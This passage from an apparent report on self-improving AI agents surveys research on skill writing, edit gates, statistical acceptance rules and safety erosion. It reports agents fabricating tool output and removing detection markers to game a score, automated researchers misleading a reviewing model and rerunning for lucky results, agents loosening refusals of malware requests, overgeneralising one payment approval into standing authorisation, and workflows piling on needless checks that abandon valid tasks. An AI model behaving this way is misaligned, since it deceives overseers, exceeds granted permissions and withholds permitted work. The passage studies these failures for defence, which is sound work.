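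The other 4.8 points came from letting the optimiser improve its own instructions. It did not change the agent's program code, which some research systems rewrite and test. Under the original instructions, the optimiser had accepted revisions that left the score unchanged even when the fault they were meant to fix remained. The improved instructions required evidence of progress on that fault, and the share of revisions with unchanged scores that the optimiser selected fell from 83% to 54%. About four fifths of the 4.8 points came from 14 tasks in maths and media, while results in science, cybersecurity and industrial work fell slightly. Tao and colleagues describe only one improved set of instructions, so a second run might have produced a better or worse one.

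Skill∞ was also weak in some areas, which the average doesn't show. The agent passed 26.7% of finance tasks with Skill∞, 28.9% with no skill and 37.8% with human-curated skills. In cybersecurity, the optimised skills made no difference, while the human-curated ones added 17 points.

SkillEvolver's original results were better than those in that table. Using Claude Opus 4.6, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reported scores of 56.9% with its skills, 43.6% with human-curated skills and 29.9% with no skills. The first round of practice and revision added 18.3 points and the second added 8.7, at a total cost of about $4 per skill. When Tao and colleagues ran the method with GPT-6 Luna, its gain over no skills fell from 27 points to 9, and its lead over human-curated skills disappeared. The newer model had less to gain, and the scoring may have differed. Two teams have now found that practice helps, but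 whether it produces better skills than people write depends on the method and the model.

Practice at this level is also expensive for a nightly job. Skill∞ processed an average of 8.7 million input tokens per skill, nearly fifteen times Hermes Agent's limit for one background review. Most of Skill∞'s input tokens, however, qualified for the discount on recently processed input.

### Does an outside score explain the gains?

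The results so far suggest that agents write useful skills when something other than the model scores their attempts, and useless ones otherwise. *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test. In its system, one model does the tasks and a second, the curator, maintains the skills. After each task, the curator reads the trajectory, the first model's own assessment of whether it succeeded, and any related skills. It can then add, update or delete a skill before the next task. This process is close to a personal agent's review and uses no outside score.

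Ouyang and colleagues also trained a version of the curator beforehand, changing its weights, and for this they did use real results. They gave it groups of related tasks and an empty skill collection. The part of its reward based on those results was

r = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ sᵢ, summed from i = 2 to n

where n is the number of tasks in the group and sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded at task i and 0 if it failed. The first task does not count because no skills existed yet. The curator therefore earned this part of its reward when its skills helped with later tasks, however well they described the task just finished. A second part, with equal weight, rewarded valid edits, and two much smaller ones rewarded useful content and short skills. In the test itself, the trained curator had only the agent's self-assessment, like the untrained one.

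The following results are for a small model, Qwen3-8B, doing the tasks.

| Who maintained the skills | Household tasks | Shopping tasks | Maths and science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no skills) | 47.9% | 9.8% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.1% | 13.6% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained | 50.7% | 13.2% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 61.2% | 16.5% | 73.8% |

The untrained curators had no outside score at any stage, but their skills helped with household and shopping tasks, so a gain does not require such a score. With two stronger models doing the household tasks, the untrained Qwen curator added 5.3 and 4.3 points. However, the simulated household and shop respond to each action, so the trajectory shows whether a door opened or a search found the product. The maths and science questions give no such response, and the small model's results on them fell by less than the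 variation between runs. As with the agent's diagnosis of its own failures, success seems to depend on whether the trajectory contains evidence from outside the model.

Real scores still appear to make the gains larger. Training the curator on later results added 8.1 points on household tasks, and success fell from 61.2% to 57.3% without grouping related tasks. The small trained curator also did better than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a strong model may write skills that a weaker one can't use well, so it makes sense to test a skill on the model that will follow it.

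SkillEvolver's comparison with skill-creator comes closest to isolating the effect of real scores. Both methods received the same practice task, but in the skill-creator version language models designed the checks and graded the work. Skill-creator reached 33.9%, 23 points below SkillEvolver. Part of that gap arose because Zhang, Zhu and colleagues did not run SkillEvolver on 20 tasks that the agent already solved reliably, and instead counted the agent's score without a skill. Skill-creator's skills cut the success rate on such tasks from 94% to 45%, which could account for around ten of the 23 points. That would leave about 13 points for all the other differences between the methods, including SkillEvolver's use of real scores.

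None of these experiments isolates the effect of the score, because the methods that had one also had more attempts, more drafts to choose from and an independent check of each draft. A cleaner test would run SkillEvolver twice on the same practice attempts, once with the real scores and once with a model's verdicts instead. Until someone does that, the safest reading is that the losses come from writing skills without first trying the task, that practice with some feedback from the environment can produce modest gains, and that reliable scores probably account for much of the remaining gains.

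A personal agent performs many tasks but seldom receives scores for them, so its nearest equivalent in SkillOS is the untrained curator. Even that curator has an advantage, because the household benchmark contains only six kinds of task and the agent soon gets another chance to use each skill. A personal agent might use a skill for filing tax returns only once a year.

### As the collection grows

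SkillEvolver writes a skill for one task and leaves maintaining a whole collection of skills to future work, but a loop that runs for months has to do that maintenance too.

The agent first has to find the right skill. SkillOS ranks skills by the words they share with the request, so "sort out the Zurich trip" may not retrieve a skill called "expense report". An agent that chooses from a list of descriptions can also miss a skill if its description is vague, or load one that doesn't apply if its description is too broad. Li and colleagues found that in the tasks where human-curated skills helped most, the descriptions were specific enough for the agent to recognise on the first reading. Neither failure produces an error message, so only a record of which skills the agent loaded would reveal it.

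Near-duplicate skills are harder to notice. Suppose the agent writes a skill for travel expenses in March and another for the monthly report in April, both with instructions for converting currencies. In June the user explains that the accountant wants the rate on the date of the receipt, and the nightly review corrects only one of the two skills. After that, the agent applies the correction only when it loads that skill, so to the user it seems to follow the instruction at random.

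The SkillOS curator reduces this risk by looking at related skills before it writes. Early in training it mostly added new skills. With more training it increasingly updated existing ones, though it rarely deleted any. A general-purpose model without that training may, like the curator early in training, add a new skill when it should correct an old one.

Skills can also conflict. One might save finished reports as PDF files, while another adds up totals from spreadsheets in the same folder. Each passes its own test, but if the agent uses the first skill, the second has no spreadsheets to add up. Testing every pair soon becomes impractical, because n skills form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 780 for 40 skills. An agent can keep the work manageable by recording which skills it has loaded together and testing only those combinations.

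Few studies have measured such conflicts. In SkillsBench, human-curated skills added 18.0 points on tasks that came with one skill, 19.0 on tasks with two or three, and 10.1 on tasks with four or more. The skills may have interfered with one another, but the tasks also differed, and Li and colleagues did not test the same task with fewer skills. Skills of standard length added 21.5 points and the longest ones added 0.7, although only five tasks had skills that long.

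Hermes Agent's curator limits the growth of the skill library mainly by archiving neglected skills. The archiving rule only counts uses, so it can't garble a skill's text. It shortens the list the agent has to choose from and removes many of the skills the agent never learned to find. But like OpenClaw's promotion score for memories, it measures use, not quality. It keeps a faulty conversion script that runs every week, and it may treat a correct skill for the annual tax return as neglected by summer. It also keeps near-duplicates if each gets some use.

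Only the curator's optional language-model mode would merge the two expense skills. Nous Research leaves it off by default, and the evidence on rewritten notes supports that choice. The merged skill has to keep every condition from both originals, but models tend to drop conditions when they rewrite notes. They can also drop working code. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found drafts that kept the right instructions but left out the helper scripts that had made the original attempts succeed. The merged skill is also likely to be longer than either original, and its description has to match both kinds of request.

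The clear advantage of merging two skills is that the next correction only has to be made once. A user who merges them can keep the originals and save one past task for each to test the merge. In a fresh session, the agent should complete both tasks with the merged skill, and the log should show that it loaded the skill without being told to. If it fails at a tax form, for example, but still completes a monthly report, the merge has probably dropped the condition that distinguished the two skills.

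## Letting an automatic check accept or reject edits

Suppose that during its nightly review of last month's travel expenses, the agent proposes changing the expense skill to convert every receipt at today's exchange rate. The change is wrong because the accountant wants the rate on the date of each receipt. Whether the mistake reaches the next report depends on the check that the edit has to pass.

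### Kinds of gate

Without an approval step, an edit takes effect immediately, as changes to skills do by default in Hermes Agent. If the agent judges its own edit, it may keep one based on a wrong lesson, because models often miss their own mistakes.

A separate model with a written rubric has a better chance of catching a bad edit. The rubric might require that the log support the edit and that the edit not contradict an existing instruction. This can stop a rule that the agent invented. But if the log contains nothing about exchange rates, the second model has no more information about the accountant's wishes than the agent does.

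The grader in Anthropic's outcomes feature is of this kind, although it judges finished work, not edits to memory. It reads the work in its own context window, so the agent's reasoning doesn't influence it. In Anthropic's own tests, agents with the feature succeeded at as much as 10 points more of their tasks than agents run in an ordinary prompting loop, and difficult tasks benefited most. Both the grader and the extra attempts that the feature allows contributed to these gains. The developer has to write the rubric. Spiral, a writing service that uses the feature, stores its editorial principles and a description of the user's voice in memory, and the grader scores drafts against both. A self-update loop with access to that memory could change the standard that its own work has to meet.

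A program test checks an edit without relying on a model's judgment. For example, software can run the revised expense skill on the March receipts and compare the total with the one the accountant accepted. If the edit makes the skill use today's exchange rate, the totals differ and the edit fails. The test would not detect an error that the same edit introduced into a Swiss tax form.

A gate based on held-out tasks can detect whether an edit makes the agent better or worse at them. The agent attempts a varied set of saved tasks with and without the edit, and the gate compares the results. This kind of gate is the most informative, but it also takes the most work, because the agent has to attempt every task twice for each edit and somebody has to collect tasks with known results.

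### What a grader's mistakes cost

Suppose a loop proposes 100 edits, 20 good and 80 bad. Each accepted good edit adds one point to the agent's results, and each accepted bad edit subtracts one. If the grader accepts 80% of the good edits and 30% of the bad ones, 16 good and 24 bad edits take effect, and the agent's results fall by 8 points.

| What the gate accepts | Good edits that take effect | Bad edits that take effect | Net result |
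|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20 | 80 | −60 |
| 80% of good edits, 30% of bad | 16 | 24 | −8 |
| 80% of good edits, 20% of bad | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 80% of good edits, 5% of bad | 16 | 4 | +12 |
| 30% of good edits, no bad ones | 6 | 0 | +6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grader that loses 8 points judges 72 of the 100 edits correctly, accepting 16 good ones and rejecting 56 bad ones. A gate that rejected every edit would judge 80 correctly. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a grader when most proposals are bad.

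If p is the share of good edits, a the grader's acceptance rate for good edits and b its acceptance rate for bad ones, the average change per proposed edit is

p × a − (1 − p) × b

The loop breaks even when b = a × p / (1 − p), where p is the share of proposed edits that are good, and a and b are the shares of good and bad edits the grader accepts. If p is 20%, the grader has to accept bad edits less than a quarter as often as good ones for the agent to improve. If p were 50%, a grader that accepts 80% of good edits and 30% of bad ones would gain 25 points per 100 proposals, so better diagnosis can make up for a mediocre grader. But if a bad edit loses three points and a good one still gains one, the break-even rate for accepting bad edits at a p of 20% falls from 20% to 6.7%. A wrong bank account number in a memory file could do far more than three times as much harm as a useful note does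 good.

Few studies report error rates for graders of this kind. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) comes close. It used a model to judge proposed changes to machine-learning code before anyone ran them. Given pairs of changes, one that had improved the result and one that had not, the model picked the improvement in 79.5% of the pairs on which it gave a verdict. If a gate had the same 79.5% accuracy on single edits, both good and bad, it would accept 15.9 of the 20 good edits and 16.4 of the 80 bad ones, slightly worse than breaking even. The model also became substantially less accurate late in the loop. Showing it similar past attempts and their outcomes raised its late accuracy to 83.5%, enough for a gain of 3.5 points in the same calculation. A personal agent seldom has such a record, because nobody measured what its earlier edits did.

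Users can roughly estimate how often their own gate accepts bad edits by submitting some they know to be bad, such as a note with the wrong account number or a skill with a condition removed. If the gate accepts none of 20, its true acceptance rate for such edits is probably below 14%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Real mistakes are usually harder to recognise than planted ones, so the gate may accept a larger share of the loop's own bad edits.

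### Loops that improved unattended

Self-improvement loops have made large gains without a person approving each change when a reliable score was used to accept or reject changes. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues let a coding agent rewrite its own program. In each round, software picks a version of the agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That version reads the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes one improvement and writes it into its own code. The new version then attempts coding tasks with automatic tests, starting with 10 and moving to larger sets if it does well.

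After 80 rounds, the agent's success rate had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, its success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. With its new code, the agent more often edited specific passages instead of replacing whole files. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

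Some of these improvements carried over to other tasks. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the original agent. The best agent from the Polyglot run beat the original by only 4.5 percentage points on SWE-bench. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the base model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks and the original agent solved 19.0%. Edits to the software around a model can therefore remain useful after a model upgrade.

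Before the experiment began, people chose benchmarks with reliable tests, supplied the first agent, isolated it from other systems, and wrote the rules for selecting versions, which the agent could not edit. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The check was also too loose for a personal agent, whose user has to use every accepted version. The archive kept any version that could still edit code, even if its score had dropped. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents, and a strict check would have rejected both. The software for a personal agent could store rejected edits and test them again later in combination with others.

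In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a simpler loop in which an agent edits the code that trains a small language model. After each edit, the agent trains the model for five minutes and checks its score (Karpathy, 2026). The score is the number of bits per byte the model needs to encode text it has not trained on, so lower is better. The agent keeps the edit if it lowers the score and discards it otherwise. It can run about 12 experiments an hour.

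According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that made training faster. Only about 3% of the experiments produced a change worth keeping, so the automatic check rejected most edits. Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. This tested the changes under new conditions, though the larger model was still fairly small and the goal was still faster training.

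The project's division of files would suit a personal agent. The project's agent edits the training code, a person writes the instructions, and a third file contains the evaluation, which the agent is told not to modify. Hermes Agent's background review can edit any skill it learns from, so if a user stores test procedures as skills, the review can change the evaluation.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describe agents that improved other models, not themselves. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on one fault in a small open-weight model, such as deception or flattery. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate evaluator. For every benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

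closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

It then took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't make up for failure on one benchmark with success on the others. A personal agent's gate could use the same calculation so that faster expense reports don't make up for worse tax forms.

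The agents improved the score on all ten faults they worked on. The best method for each fault also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault showed improvement in almost every case. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the result did not generalise, so a user whose automatic check is a single saved task may accept edits that help only on that task.

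Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it is partly due to luck.

This project took more human work to set up than the other two. Researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark before including it. A monitoring model had to approve the code for every method, and the operating system blocked the agents from accessing the held-out data.

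Even so, the gate's check for harm to general ability was weak. It rejected a method only if the new score's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original's. With 200 test prompts, that rule misses most drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and every method passed. The gate could rule out only large drops, although Anthropic's summary describes the fixes as not degrading capabilities. A safer rule accepts an edit only when the data rule out a loss larger than the user is willing to accept. That rule needs many more tasks, because it requires evidence that any loss is acceptably small.

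### Which personal tasks have a score

In all three projects, each edit soon received a score from outside the agent. The most similar personal tasks involve software. Willison (2026) describes how Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, a program that fills in web page templates. The test suite checked that the program still worked, and a benchmark measured its speed. The resulting code ran 53% faster. A user could apply the same method to a slow backup script, testing whether the backed-up files restore correctly and using running time as the score.

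Some office work can be partly scored. Software can check whether an expense total matches the accountant's figure, whether a converted document opens, and whether the agent filed an email the way the user filed similar ones. But results often come too slowly. Autoresearch gets twelve scores an hour, while a monthly expense report gives only twelve a year. Replaying old reports gives more scores, as long as the accountant's rules have not changed.

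No program can compute how good a condolence letter or a choice of hotel is. A program can check the letter's address or the booking's dates, but a check limited to those details will accept an edit that makes every letter colder. A count of the user's corrections could score any kind of task, but it falls both when the work improves and when the user stops reading closely.

### How a loop games its gate

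When a score decides which edits survive, some will survive because they raise the score without doing what its designer wanted. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, the base model sometimes wrote text during long sessions that looked like the output of a tool it had never run, including reports that all tests had passed. Zhang and colleagues reran the loop with a new score that rewarded versions for avoiding this. The score relied on markers that the agent's software added to the log whenever a tool really ran.

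One version earned the maximum score after only two modifications. It had removed the markers the detector looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone, and kept producing false tool output. The best version that did not cheat scored 1.67 out of 2, so a gate based only on the score would have selected the version that cheated. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detection code from the agent during self-modification and found that such gaming was more frequent without this precaution. However, hiding the code did not protect the records it read. For a personal agent, the equivalent safeguard is a log written by software that the loop cannot edit.

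Chen and colleagues used a language model to search 1,601 runs of their automated researchers for cheating and to confirm the cases it found. It confirmed cheating in 39 runs, or 2.4%. Some agents copied the format of a benchmark into their training data, and some described a forbidden plan to the reviewing model in misleading terms. Neither approach got a method into the top three of its leaderboard. The count leaves out any cheating the search missed, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

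In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent reran the same method in case it scored higher. In one case, the agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". It was the only kind of cheating that worked, and one lucky rerun reached the top three. Unlike tampering, which leaves evidence in the code, a lucky rerun looks like any other success. An automatic check can also accept an edit because of a lucky score when the agent isn't trying to cheat.

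### Testing one edit after another

Suppose the loop proposes 50 edits that make no difference, and the gate uses a one-sided 5% test, which accepts a useless edit one time in twenty. The gate accepts an average of 2.5 of the 50 edits. If the tests are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 92%.

Many loops use a looser rule and keep any edit that raises the score. Suppose a useless edit changes the results of four tasks in a set of thirty, and each result is equally likely to get better or worse. At least three of the four will improve 31% of the time, which raises the score, so the gate accepts the edit. The losing grader in the earlier calculation accepted bad edits at about the same rate. At 31%, the gate would accept around 16 of the 50 bad edits in that calculation.

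*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the effect on small language models that edited their own instructions for school maths and science questions. The loop tested every edit on the same 40 problems, and the researcher checked accepted edits on 120 fresh ones. With no real improvement available, the keep-if-better rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. Between 72% and 100% of them failed to help on the fresh problems, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. The models were far smaller than those behind current personal agents, and each result averages only five runs. However, the rule accepted these edits because scores on a small test are noisy, and a larger model doesn't remove that noise.

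Reusing the same tasks makes the check even less reliable, because the results of earlier tests shape later edits. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this problem from two that would arise even when every task is new, which are picking the luckiest of several candidates and running many tests. For example, after an edit fails on a saved expense report because of a missing currency symbol, the loop may use that result to propose a rule about the symbol. The new edit then passes a test that it was written to pass, so an ordinary significance test is no longer valid.

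The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot show that a reused score can overstate improvement. The best agent's success rate rose by 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and by 16.5 points on the full benchmark. Most of the improvement was real, but selection on those 50 tasks probably accounts for part of the gap.

### Remedies and their costs

Testing each edit on fresh tasks removes the problem of reusing tasks, but it requires a steady supply of tasks with known answers, which, as ZayxShawn points out, such loops rarely have. A user with 20 tasks a day can't supply 30 checked ones every night. Testing a week's edits together takes fewer tasks, but a bad edit may then be accepted along with several good ones.

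A less demanding compromise is to keep two test sets. *MAGNET* (2026) describes a system that builds specialised models automatically, using one set to find errors, choose between versions and decide when to stop. The paper warns that the chosen model may become tuned to that set, and recommends a separate one for reporting the final results. A personal agent's software could use one set every night and the other once every few months. The second set can reveal that the nightly scores have come to overstate the agent's performance, although it does not stop bad edits.

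Stricter thresholds reduce false acceptances but also reject more good edits. Dividing the 5% allowance across 50 edits gives each one a limit of 0.1%. An edit that loses no tasks then needs ten wins to pass, compared with five for a single test at 5%. The tester also has to know the number of edits in advance, which is a problem for a nightly job because it has no planned end.

ZayxShawn's PACE rule lets the tester look at the results after every task and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It runs the current and edited versions on the same tasks and ignores tasks where both succeed or both fail. The rule starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the edited version succeeds, and halves it whenever only the current version succeeds. The edit takes effect if the stake reaches 20. If the edit is no better than the current version, the stake does not grow on average,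 so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

The stake reaches 20 after eight wins in a row, or after ten wins and one loss. Large improvements pass quickly, but small ones take many tasks. If an edit wins 10% of tasks and loses 5%, a gain of five percentage points, the stake takes roughly 500 tasks on average to reach 20.

In ZayxShawn's main experiments, PACE accepted one large improvement planted among noisy edits and nothing else, using about 18% fewer test problems than the keep-if-better rule. When the planted improvement was smaller, PACE's caution limited its gain to 14 points, compared with 18 for the keep-if-better rule, even though 17% of the edits the latter accepted were false. The 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so 50 useless edits could still produce 2.5 false acceptances on average. The proof does not cover edits that the loop designed using earlier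 results on the same tasks.

A reusable holdout addresses that last problem by restricting what the loop learns from the test. In REUSE, the method of Sun and colleagues, the loop finds out only which edit the gate accepted, if any, and never sees scores or individual results. It can then learn about the test tasks only from the sequence of decisions. The method counts all the sequences that could have occurred and divides the allowance for error among them. With K candidate edits per round, the allowance for one comparison in round t, after p acceptances, is

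δ = α × w × v / (C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1))

Here α is the allowance for the whole run, w = 1 / [t(t + 1)] and v = 1 / [(p + 1)(p + 2)] are weights that shrink as the run continues, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p acceptances in the earlier rounds. If the method's assumptions hold, the chance that it accepts any false improvement during the run is at most α.

The allowance shrinks quickly. With α at 5%, one edit per round, and half of each allowance reserved for estimating total progress, an edit with no losses needs 8 wins to pass in the first round. In round 50, it needs 18 wins if the gate has accepted no earlier edits and 43 if it has accepted five. A set of thirty tasks can't provide 43 wins, so no edit could pass at that point. Even with 2,000 tasks, of which an edit changes 15%, the smallest gain the method can reliably detect is about 3 points in the first round and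 7 points in round 50 after five acceptances.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a loop that improved a program for classifying forest cover. The loop ran for 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round and either 2,000 or 10,000 test examples. REUSE accepted no false edits, while up to 20.7% of the edits accepted under competing rules were false. But REUSE's final program was no better than those from the best competing rules, with results within 0.04 percentage points. In this experiment, the false edits accepted by the best competing rules did little lasting harm, and the advantage of REUSE was a trustworthy record of improvements.

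Other rules for self-modifying agents also spread an error allowance over many edits. *SGM* (Statistical Gödel Machine, 2025) counts every confirmation test, including failed ones, and treats an accepted edit with no effect as an error. It points out that certifying one trained model does not certify the procedure that produced it. Likewise, even if tonight's edit passes legitimately, that may be little evidence about tomorrow's edit.

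*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) builds on SGM and accounts for the way an accepted edit changes the conditions under which the gate judges it. For example, once an agent handles simple receipts well, its user may start to send difficult ones. The method corrects for this shift and rejects edits in doubtful cases, but the paper does not claim to prove that the combined system is safe.

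When a bad edit would do little harm, as with notes about formatting, a limit on the share of accepted edits that are bad could work better than a guarantee against accepting any. In the earlier calculation, the gate that let through 16 good edits and 4 bad ones gained 12 points, twice as much as the gate that let through 6 good edits and no bad ones. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) presents a rule that controls errors across rounds and reports higher final scores than SGM and PACE in its own experiments. The stricter guarantee makes more sense for edits that affect payments or permissions, where a single mistake can outweigh many small gains.

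On a set of thirty saved tasks, most edits will neither break a task nor improve results on enough tasks to show that they help. The user has to decide in advance whether the automatic check accepts those edits, rejects them or holds them for a person to review.

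## What is lost over many cycles

An edit can pass all thirty saved tasks and still break something that none of them covers. Suppose each weekly cycle has a 2% chance of breaking something that worked. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65%. If the cycle runs every night with the same risk, a failure within the year is almost certain.

A 2% risk would be low by published standards. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a gate that tries to disprove each proposed update before saving it. Its better settings kept the rate of harmful updates between 2.5% and 4.5%, typically using 20 to 40 verifier calls per proposal. At one update a week, those rates would give a 73% to 91% chance of at least one harmful update in a year.

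This arithmetic assumes that every cycle carries the same independent risk. It also counts breaks that the user notices and repairs the next day, which do little harm. Small losses that nobody notices may do more harm. If each weekly cycle lowers the agent's success rate by half a percentage point, the rate will be 26 points lower after a year, but no test a user could realistically run would detect the change from one week to the next. The tester should therefore compare the agent with a frozen copy from before the loop started, not with last week's version.

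Repeated self-improvement can weaken an agent's earlier abilities, its safe behaviour, or its adherence to the user's wishes. Each needs its own check, because an agent can keep two and lose the third. For example, an agent that learns to offer every customer a refund may still write good emails and refuse to write malware while costing its owner money.

### Earlier abilities

Yu and colleagues call the loss of earlier abilities capability erosion. It occurs at update t if

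L_old(Rₜ) > L_old(Rₜ₋₁)

where R is whatever the loop can change, such as the memory or the skills, and L_old is the average loss on earlier kinds of task (a higher loss means worse results). They also derive how much damage a small update does. If no small change could improve the agent on the old tasks, a step towards a new kind of task raises the old loss by about

(η² / 2) × gᵀHg

Here η sets the size of the step, g is the slope of the new task's loss and sets the step's direction, and H describes how sharply the old loss rises in each direction. The damage therefore depends on both the size of the update and whether it disturbs something the old tasks rely on. The derivation requires a state that can change smoothly, as a model's weights can, so it applies to text files only by analogy. The analogy still fits a personal agent, since changing one line about exchange rates can affect every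 expense report, while adding a long skill for booking restaurants may affect no existing task.

The experiments covered four kinds of change. For each, one loop updated the agent freely and another followed a rule meant to preserve earlier abilities. The table gives one model's result on earlier tasks for each kind except memory, where it gives the average of two models.

| What the loop changed | Order of tasks | Free updating | With preservation |
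|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Simple customer service, then complex | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Skills | Algebra, then geometry, then number theory | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| Model weights | Anatomy, then biochemistry, then dentistry | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| Memory | Three areas of maths, then geometry | 81.6% | 83.3% |

Both columns show results after the loops had run, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the agent lost. For memory, Yu and colleagues also give the score before the new tasks, which was 83.9%. That score fell by 2.3 points with free updating and by less than one point with preservation. These effects are small and come from a single random seed, and the agent had learned from only 30 problems in each area.

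The gap for workflows is much larger, but it was measured on 68 simple tasks. The percentages are averages across three fields of customer service, and correspond to 27 tasks solved with free updating and 35 with preservation. A difference of eight tasks could be due to chance, although a smaller model also did better with preservation.

The evolved workflows suggest how erosion happens. After failures on complex tasks, the free loop kept adding validation steps. Each addition was reasonable, but together they made the agent reject valid actions that were slightly unusual and abandon tasks it could have finished. A personal agent could develop the same problem if it added a check after every botched invoice. The preserving loop gave the rewriting model a reminder of the original workflow's goals, output rules and known pitfalls. It also did better than the free loop on the complex tasks,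 33.4% against 23.9%, so preservation did not hinder new learning.

In the skills experiment, the loss had a different cause. The agent could keep only 30 skills, and the software deleted the least used ones to make room. Geometry skills fell out of use once the agent moved on to number theory. Hermes Agent's curator similarly selects neglected skills, but it archives them instead of deleting them. The preserving loop merged related skills and protected those that had been useful before.

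Erosion does not always occur. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, tested agents on simulated trading. Each agent learned from two episodes of one kind of market and then from three episodes of other kinds. After every update, the researchers froze the agent's files and tested a read-only copy on held-out episodes. They measured the loss as

L = max(0, Y₂ − Y₅)

where Y₂ is the score on the original kind of market after the second update and Y₅ is the score after the fifth. Since L can never be negative, chance alone gives even an unchanging agent a positive average loss, so they subtracted the loss of an agent that never updated.

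Eight of the nine methods lost less than the unchanging agent. The exception, SkillOpt, lost an average of 0.53 more on the benchmark's scale, but 5.20 more in the worst tenth of cases. That tenth accounts for nearly all of the excess, since a tenth of 5.20 is 0.52. If personal agents behave similarly, most users of a faulty loop will notice nothing and a few will lose a lot, so a good average across users is weak evidence about any one agent. The experiment also covered only five updates, less than a week of nightly cycles, so it can't show what happens over a year.

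Lin and colleagues also found that no method adapted reliably when they reversed a rule the agents had learned. An agent that remembers how the accountant wanted reports last year may still get them wrong if the accountant has since changed the rules.

### Safe behaviour

An agent can become less safe by learning from harmless work. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight model, work on real software repairs for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. Without the saved strategies, the agent refused 159 requests and carried out one. With the same base model and the strategies in its input, it refused 87 and carried out 33. The other 40 responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

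Optimising a workflow had a similar effect. Software reorganised how an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B wrote code, and the best version generated three answers and chose one. The agent's refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The selection step tended to pick the more detailed answer, which helps with ordinary programming but makes a response to a malware request more dangerous.

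In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on seven models. The agents learned from harmless web and household tasks and then received harmful requests. Every model carried out more harmful requests after learning, on all three safety tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17% to 23% on a web browsing test, and GPT-4o went from 37% to 50%. These increases are much smaller than a drop in refusals from 99% to 54%, but they are more consistent.

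The experiments also ruled out the simpler explanation that any longer prompt makes a model less careful. In a second set of runs, in which agents kept learning as they worked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 22% of the harmful web requests. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length, the figure returned to 17%. GPT-4o carried out 51% with experience and 38% with the extra instructions.

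The researchers then read cases in which saved experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the saved notes were instructions for doing a task, such as opening a container and placing an object in it. They were harmless in themselves but did not include anything about when to stop. Retrieving more of them at once made the agent less safe. Safety usually fell early in learning and did not recover on its own.

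Storing examples of refusals limited the damage, but the agents then refused more harmless requests and completed fewer ordinary tasks. A user who adds warnings to a memory file therefore also has to check whether the agent has become too cautious.

Saved experience can also turn a single permission into a general one. If the user approves one payment to a plumber, the agent might record in its nightly review that she approves payments to the plumber, then pay the next invoice without asking. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey, cites work in which false memories of authorization led to unauthorized actions. In experiments reported in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), such failures arose without poisoned memory or hostile instructions, even though the agent's prompts said to preserve authorization.

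A gate that measures only task success will not detect these changes, and may even favour an agent that asks fewer questions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues more generally that evidence of greater capability does not show that an agent is safe.

### Tools that carry a flaw forward

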